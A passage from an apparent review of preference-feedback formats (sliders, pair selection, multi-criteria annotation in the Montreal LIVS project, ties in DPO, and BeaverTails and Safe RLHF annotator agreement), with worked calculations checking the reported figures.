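A slider is a finer version of the graded scale. If someone moves it a fifth of the way toward B, the program can treat B's advantage over A as a fifth of the advantage that person would call a strong preference. That gives an equation for the objective weights, whereas a plain choice gives only an inequality.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) compared a slider with 21 positions to a choice between two options that also allowed "about equal". Participants trained a robot to serve a drink the way they liked, considering five factors, including the type of drink, the robot's speed and whether its arm passed over a pan. They gave ten answers in each format. Eighteen people judged mostly random pairs in one experiment, and 14 judged pairs that the program had selected in another.

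| Measure | Better format |
|---|---|
| Ease, as rated by participants | Choice |
| Prediction of ten further slider answers | Slider |
| Participants' rating of the trained robot | No significant difference |

The prediction test favours the slider because the further answers were also given on a slider. The slider was also less precise than it appeared. The researchers estimated from a pilot that the typical error was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, or three and a half positions. Under their model, someone who truly leans toward one option by 0.3 would put the slider on the other option's side 16% of the time. This may be why better predictions didn't lead to a noticeably better robot. Participants didn't find the slider more expressive, either.

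Like the graded scales for chatbots, neither format in Wilde and colleagues' study separates indifference from incomparability.

### Choosing pairs that are easier to answer

A developer can also leave the format alone and choose better pairs. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, select each pair by its expected information:

information = program's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty

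Suppose the program thinks a person's weight on speed is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a weight of 0.8 picks drive A over drive B 80% of the time, and a person with a weight of 0.2 does so 3% of the time. The program's uncertainty about the answer is 0.98 bits and the person's averages 0.46, so the answer gives the program an average of 0.52 bits of information about the weight. If the two drives are identical, both uncertainties are one bit and the answer gives no information. An older method, called volume removal, doesn't subtract the person's uncertainty and can rate a pair of identical drives as an ideal question.

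Fifteen people tried both methods in two simulated tasks, one of them driving, and 12 tried them with a real robot arm. In each task they answered 15 forced choices from each method and rated how easy each question was. They found the new method's questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the program learned from those questions. So choosing better pairs improved the result and reduced the effort per answer, with no change to the format. Some of that gain arose because the older method quite often showed people options they couldn't tell apart.

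The formula rates a question as easy if each possible person would have a clear overall favourite, so it can be wrong about how hard conflicting pairs are, just as distinguishability queries can. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on how accurately it models the person.

The "about equal" option was tested only with simulated users, whose threshold for noticing a difference follows the same formula as Rao and Kupper's. The option reduced wrong answers, but the simulation couldn't show how often real people would use it to avoid a difficult choice.

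### No separate button for incomparable options

None of these user studies both varied the number of objectives and let people report indifference separately from incomparability. The table lists what people could do if they didn't want to name a winner.

| Study | Objectives | Alternative to naming a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Zintgraf and colleagues | 3 or 11 | Put both options in one group, in clustering |
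| Shankar and colleagues | 3 settings | Explain in their own words, in free language |
| Peng and colleagues | 6, of which 1, 3 or 6 mattered | None |
| Basu and colleagues | 7 | Skip the question |
| Merker and colleagues | 4 | None |
| Wilde and colleagues | 5 | Choose "about equal" or the middle of the slider |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 4 in the driving task | None, but people also reported whether they could tell the options apart |

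The small trial by Adikari and colleagues did offer both answers, but only to two of the paper's authors.

Comparing times across the studies can't fill the gap. A pairwise answer took about 4 seconds for job offers with three attributes, 8 to 11 seconds for traffic plans with 11 objectives, and 44 seconds for a kitchen robot with three settings. The robot comparisons took longest because people had to watch videos, not because they had more objectives to weigh.

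## Records from large annotation projects

In large annotation projects, people give feedback for weeks on the material that developers use to train models. The records show which feedback formats the teams abandoned, how the teams used the answers, and sometimes how often annotators agreed. They are weaker evidence of how much effort each format takes, because the teams set out to build a dataset rather than compare formats.

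### Six criteria for images of public space

*LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-year project in Montreal to improve a program that generates images of parks, streets and squares. Residents and community organisations came up with 634 ideas about what makes a public space good for everyone. Participants and researchers merged these into six objectives, called criteria in the project: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

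Eighteen annotators then compared images two at a time. For each criterion, they moved a slider between −1 (strongly prefer the left image) and +1 (strongly prefer the right), with 0 as neutral. In pilot trials, people found it difficult to rate all six criteria and lost their sense of progress, so the team showed three, drawn at random for each pair. Mushkani (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI*, attributes the problem to cognitive fatigue. But six sliders also took up screen space, making the images smaller and their details harder to see. The evidence comes from participants' comments, without workload scores or a timed comparison, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty came from the number of criteria and how much from the smaller images.

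Dropping half the criteria from each question lost less information than one might expect. Each criterion still appears in half of the questions, and any two appear together in one question out of five. Over the project's 37,710 usable comparisons, safety and inclusivity would appear together about 7,500 times, or about 420 times per annotator.

The team told annotators to spend 15 to 30 seconds on each pair. The website stopped them after 90 pairs, which the team expected to take about 25 minutes, or about 17 seconds per pair and under six seconds per slider. These are planned times, and annotators may have gone faster or slower.

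### Checking the project's totals

Mushkani and colleagues report five batches of about 750 comparisons per participant. At that rate, eighteen participants would have produced about 67,500 comparisons, but the raw total is 42,235.

| Comparisons | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| 67,500 | 18 people, five batches of 750 |
| 54,000 | 18 people, the four batches planned in the instructions |
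| 42,235 | Raw total |
| 37,710 | Usable comparisons |
| 35,510 | Kept for training |

The raw total equals about 56 full batches, whereas 18 people doing five each would make 90. Most likely, some people skipped batches or stopped partway. At least two joined late. The totals can't show whether those who skipped or stopped were tired by the format or just busy. If the format tired them, that would bias the dataset toward people who coped with it.

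The last two rows differ by 2,200, which is the number of comparisons the team collected afterwards to evaluate the trained program, according to the 2025 paper. The 37,710 therefore probably includes them. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, instead reports 2,100 evaluation comparisons, which matches the sum of the published outcomes. Both papers multiply 37,710 by three to get about 113,130 verdicts on single criteria. Annotators had to answer only one of the three sliders, so that total is better read as a maximum.

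The team removed quality-control items and incomplete submissions before training. This is ordinary practice, but incomplete submissions may be the best sign of where annotators got tired or stuck.

### From three sliders to one winner

The team trained the image program with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs a winner and a loser for each pair. They reduced each slider to "left" or "right" and took a majority vote across the three criteria. They didn't train on neutral comparisons.

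An annotator might slightly prefer the left image on safety and comfort but strongly prefer the right one on accessibility, because only that one has a ramp. The label would still be "left". If each criterion were equally likely to favour either image, independently of the others, three quarters of the labels would contradict one of the annotator's judgements. The label can also depend on which criteria are drawn. When three of the six criteria favour each image, half of the possible draws produce "left" and half "right", even if the annotator never changes their mind.

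So the project collected separate verdicts but trained on something close to a forced choice. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that the vote may hide which criteria drove a preference, which is the credit-assignment ambiguity that separate verdicts are supposed to remove. But the original answers still exist, so another team could train a separate model on each criterion.

In the evaluation, 25 residents compared images from the trained program with images from the original one. They preferred the trained program 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. The trained program won 70% of comparisons if we drop the neutral answers, 60% if we split them evenly, and 33% if we count them as a separate outcome.

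Mushkani reports a neutral share of 52.4% (95% confidence interval 50.2% to 54.5%). This interval treats all 2,100 answers as independent, but each resident gave 84 on average. With a correlation of only 0.05 between answers from the same person, the interval should be more than twice as wide.

### What a neutral slider means

The instructions allowed the centre position when neither image fitted the criterion or when both fitted it equally. They also warned that centre positions provide no distinct preference data, which probably discouraged some people from using them. Conflict between two criteria should have shown up as sliders pointing in opposite directions. But a single broad criterion can also contain conflicts. Someone judging inclusivity, for example, might have to weigh an image's signs in several languages against its lack of anywhere to pray.

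Several findings suggest that people often chose neutral because they saw too little difference between the images. Images generated from residents' prompts drew fewer neutral answers than images generated from a language model's prompts. Neutral answers were also more common for inclusivity and diversity, which participants found hard to judge from pictures. The instructions may have made diversity even harder to judge, because they told annotators to judge the space and ignore any people in it.

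Mushkani checked whether visual similarity and poor image quality could explain the neutral answers. Both made neutral answers more common, but many remained for inclusivity and diversity even when the images were clear and looked different. He takes this as a sign that people disagree about these criteria. However, the software measured overall visual similarity, so the check doesn't rule out that the images lacked the information needed to judge inclusivity or diversity. For example, a sunny plaza and a snowy alley look very different, but neither may show who feels welcome there.

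Visibility may also explain why training helped some criteria more than others. Comfort and invitingness had the most annotations and improved most clearly, which Mushkani and colleagues interpret as a sign that more data would help. But each criterion was equally likely to appear, so comfort probably got more definite answers because people can see a bench. They can see an added bench just as easily in the evaluation.

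### Ties in preference training

Discarding neutral answers isn't the only option for DPO. The method compares the program being trained with the version it started from. Let m measure how much more training has raised the probability of the first response than that of the second, on a logarithmic scale. If the first response won, the loss is

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−m)))

At the start of training, m is zero. If a developer settles ties by tossing a coin, the loss pushes m away from zero at half its maximum strength, and the program learns a preference that nobody expressed. With Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's formula for ties, the loss on a tied pair is lowest when m is zero. The pair therefore has no effect at first, but it pulls m back towards zero if other examples lead the program to favour one of the tied responses.

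*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* tested ordinary DPO and two variants that account for ties, using translation and summarisation tasks. Training on tied pairs kept the model closer to its starting point with all three methods, but worsened results only with ordinary DPO.

This would only partly suit the Montreal project. Holding the program back is right when two images are equally good. But annotators also used the centre when neither image fitted, for example because both lacked ramps. A tie trains the program to treat the two images alike, so it can't learn from that label to avoid both.

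### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Chatbot developers often face the same problem with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. A clear answer to a request for help with a crime is both helpful and harmful, while a refusal is neither. In 2023, two Peking University projects collected a separate judgment for each objective, using a chatbot that is now long out of date.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) employed more than 70 crowdworkers for *BeaverTails*. After two weeks, they replaced their first format, in which annotators did everything in one pass, with a two-stage one. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then saw several answers to the same question, with these labels attached, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Ji and colleagues credit the two stages with bringing annotators' judgments closer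 to those of the researchers. Practice and clearer instructions could also have contributed, since the change came after two weeks of work.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used the same procedure to train one model of helpfulness and another of harm, called the cost model. They then trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit, instead of weighting the two objectives. The program raises the penalty for harm while the chatbot is over the limit and lowers it while the chatbot is under. The developer still makes a value judgement by choosing the limit, but annotators never have to trade one objective against the other.

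Comparisons alone, even perfectly reliable ones, can't provide the zero point that a limit needs. If annotators say only that answer A is more harmful than answer B, costs of 3 and 1 fit that judgment as well as costs of 1 and −1. Labelling A "unsafe" and B "safe" favours the second pair, because the cost model learns to put unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below.

Drago and colleagues group this approach with others that split a problem with several objectives into several single-objective problems. Adikari and colleagues use separate teachers, which divides the work further because no annotator has to judge for more than one model.

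### How often annotators agreed

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare, because two people who guess between two options agree half the time. Statisticians correct for this with kappa (κ), which is zero for the agreement expected by chance and one for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table includes two smaller checks by language model researchers. In *Athena* (2024), three people judged how safely and helpfully an AI agent had carried out tasks. In *SHARD* (2026), three people per item compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers on each objective and could answer "tie". The kappas for the Peking projects are rough calculations from the published percentages, assuming that people would agree on comparisons 50% of the time by chance.

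| Project | What people judged | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BeaverTails* | Safe or unsafe, one answer | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| *BeaverTails* | More helpful | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| *BeaverTails* | More harmless | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| *Safe RLHF* | More helpful | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Safer | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Better overall | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| *Athena* | Safety | | 0.76 |
| *Athena* | Helpfulness | | 0.44 |
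| *SHARD* | More helpful | | 0.48 |

The three *Safe RLHF* rows are the most relevant because they compare separate verdicts with an overall one. If every pair has a right answer and annotators make errors independently, the agreement rates imply error rates of about 19% for helpfulness, 21% for safety and 26% for the overall verdict. By the measure used for simulated annotators, the two separate verdicts together carry up to 0.55 bits, and the overall verdict carries 0.18. At that upper limit, the separate verdicts would yield more information per minute unless they took more than three times as long.

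That calculation probably makes separate verdicts look better than they are, because people can disagree overall without anyone making a mistake. If everyone sees that A is more helpful and B is safer, but 70% of annotators put safety first and the rest put helpfulness first, two annotators picked at random will always agree on each objective but will agree on the better answer only 58% of the time. Such differences in priorities may explain some of the missing agreement in the last *Safe RLHF* row.

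The result also looks less certain when compared with *BeaverTails*. Annotators for *BeaverTails* gave separate verdicts under the same procedure and agreed on 61% to 62% of comparisons, no more than *Safe RLHF*'s annotators did on overall verdicts. Agreement on helpfulness differs by about seven percentage points between the two projects, as much as it differs between formats within *Safe RLHF*. Different questions, answers or workers could each produce a gap of that size.

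In *BeaverTails*, annotators agreed much more when labelling one answer as safe or unsafe than when comparing two answers for harmlessness. The rules required them to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, which should have made the comparisons easier. Perhaps the hard part was ranking two unsafe answers, such as one that insults a group of people and one that explains how to steal a car.

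### Why annotators disagree

A low agreement figure doesn't show why annotators disagreed. *Athena* attributes its low figure for helpfulness to annotators having no shared definition of the word. That explanation fits the gap between 0.44 and 0.76, since fatigue should have affected both judgements. In *SHARD*, most of the disagreement on helpfulness was two against one. All three annotators chose different answers for only one of the 50 pairs, whereas random guessing among three options would produce about 11 such pairs.

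In a related study, the Montreal researchers measured agreement on each objective when people judged photographs of real streets. Twelve people rated 20 images for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity, then discussed them in groups and rated them again together. Mushkani reports more agreement on aesthetics than on inclusivity. Discussion increased agreement on all four criteria but didn't remove the differences. When 17 people ranked seven images on 12 criteria, agreement on "inclusive" and "practical" was around zero or below. The ranking task used a different format and more criteria, so either difference could have lowered agreement.

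If annotators agree more after discussion, the criteria may have been vague at first, or some annotators may have given way to a confident speaker. Asking them to rate the images again on their own a week later would help to distinguish these explanations. Annotators may also disagree because their needs differ. In the image project, participants with mobility difficulties typically gave lower scores for accessibility or safety, and a missing ramp matters more to someone who uses a wheelchair. However, the project had only 18 annotators, so each such group is very small.

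The causes leave different traces, provided that a project keeps the right data:

| Cause | Expected pattern | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More neutral or contradictory answers late in a session | Time and order of every answer |
| Too little to see | Everyone hesitates over the same pairs | Several people's answers to each pair |
| Vague criterion | Agreement rises once people share a definition | Answers and reasons before and after the change |
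| Different values | People repeat their own answers but still disagree with others who share the definition | Annotator identities and repeated pairs |

Repeated pairs are especially useful because they help separate random errors from differences of opinion. Suppose annotators give the same answer on retest 82% of the time, which corresponds to random errors in 10% of answers. Two people with identical opinions would then also agree 82% of the time. If they agree only 62% of the time, random errors can't explain all the disagreement, and they would hold the same opinion on about 69% of pairs. But if people repeat their own answers only 62% of the time, random errors alone could explain all the disagreement. If the 68% retest rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is typical, the Peking annotators agreed with one another nearly as often as they would have repeated their own answers.

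Mushkani and colleagues did not publish an agreement rate for the image project, but others may be able to calculate one from the released data. The team kept about four images per prompt, giving roughly 20,000 possible pairs of images that share a prompt. If annotators compared only these pairs, the 37,710 comparisons must include many repeats. *BeaverTails* also asked annotators how certain they were of each answer. When two annotators disagree, they probably have different standards if both are very certain, but they may just be guessing if both are unsure.

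### Missing comparisons

None of these projects reports assigning annotators to formats at random. Teams changed a format when it caused problems, and the people, the instructions and the amount of practice often changed too. The Montreal team moved from six criteria to three after a pilot, and the Peking team moved from one stage to two after two weeks. Both decisions seem reasonable, but neither provides a measurement of the format's effect on reliability.

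*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a newer dataset, comes closer to allowing a comparison of formats. It contains 166,800 preferences, some given as overall verdicts and some as separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports that both kinds work for training, but it doesn't show which kind people give more reliably. Showing that would require random assignment to formats and a record of how long each answer took.

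Such a comparison would also have to include the answers that teams usually discard during cleaning, such as "incomparable" labels, half-finished forms and failed attention checks. Without them, researchers who later download the dataset see only the people and pairs for which the format worked. Publishing the discarded answers, with the reason for each removal, would take little work and would show whether they cluster on pairs where objectives conflict.
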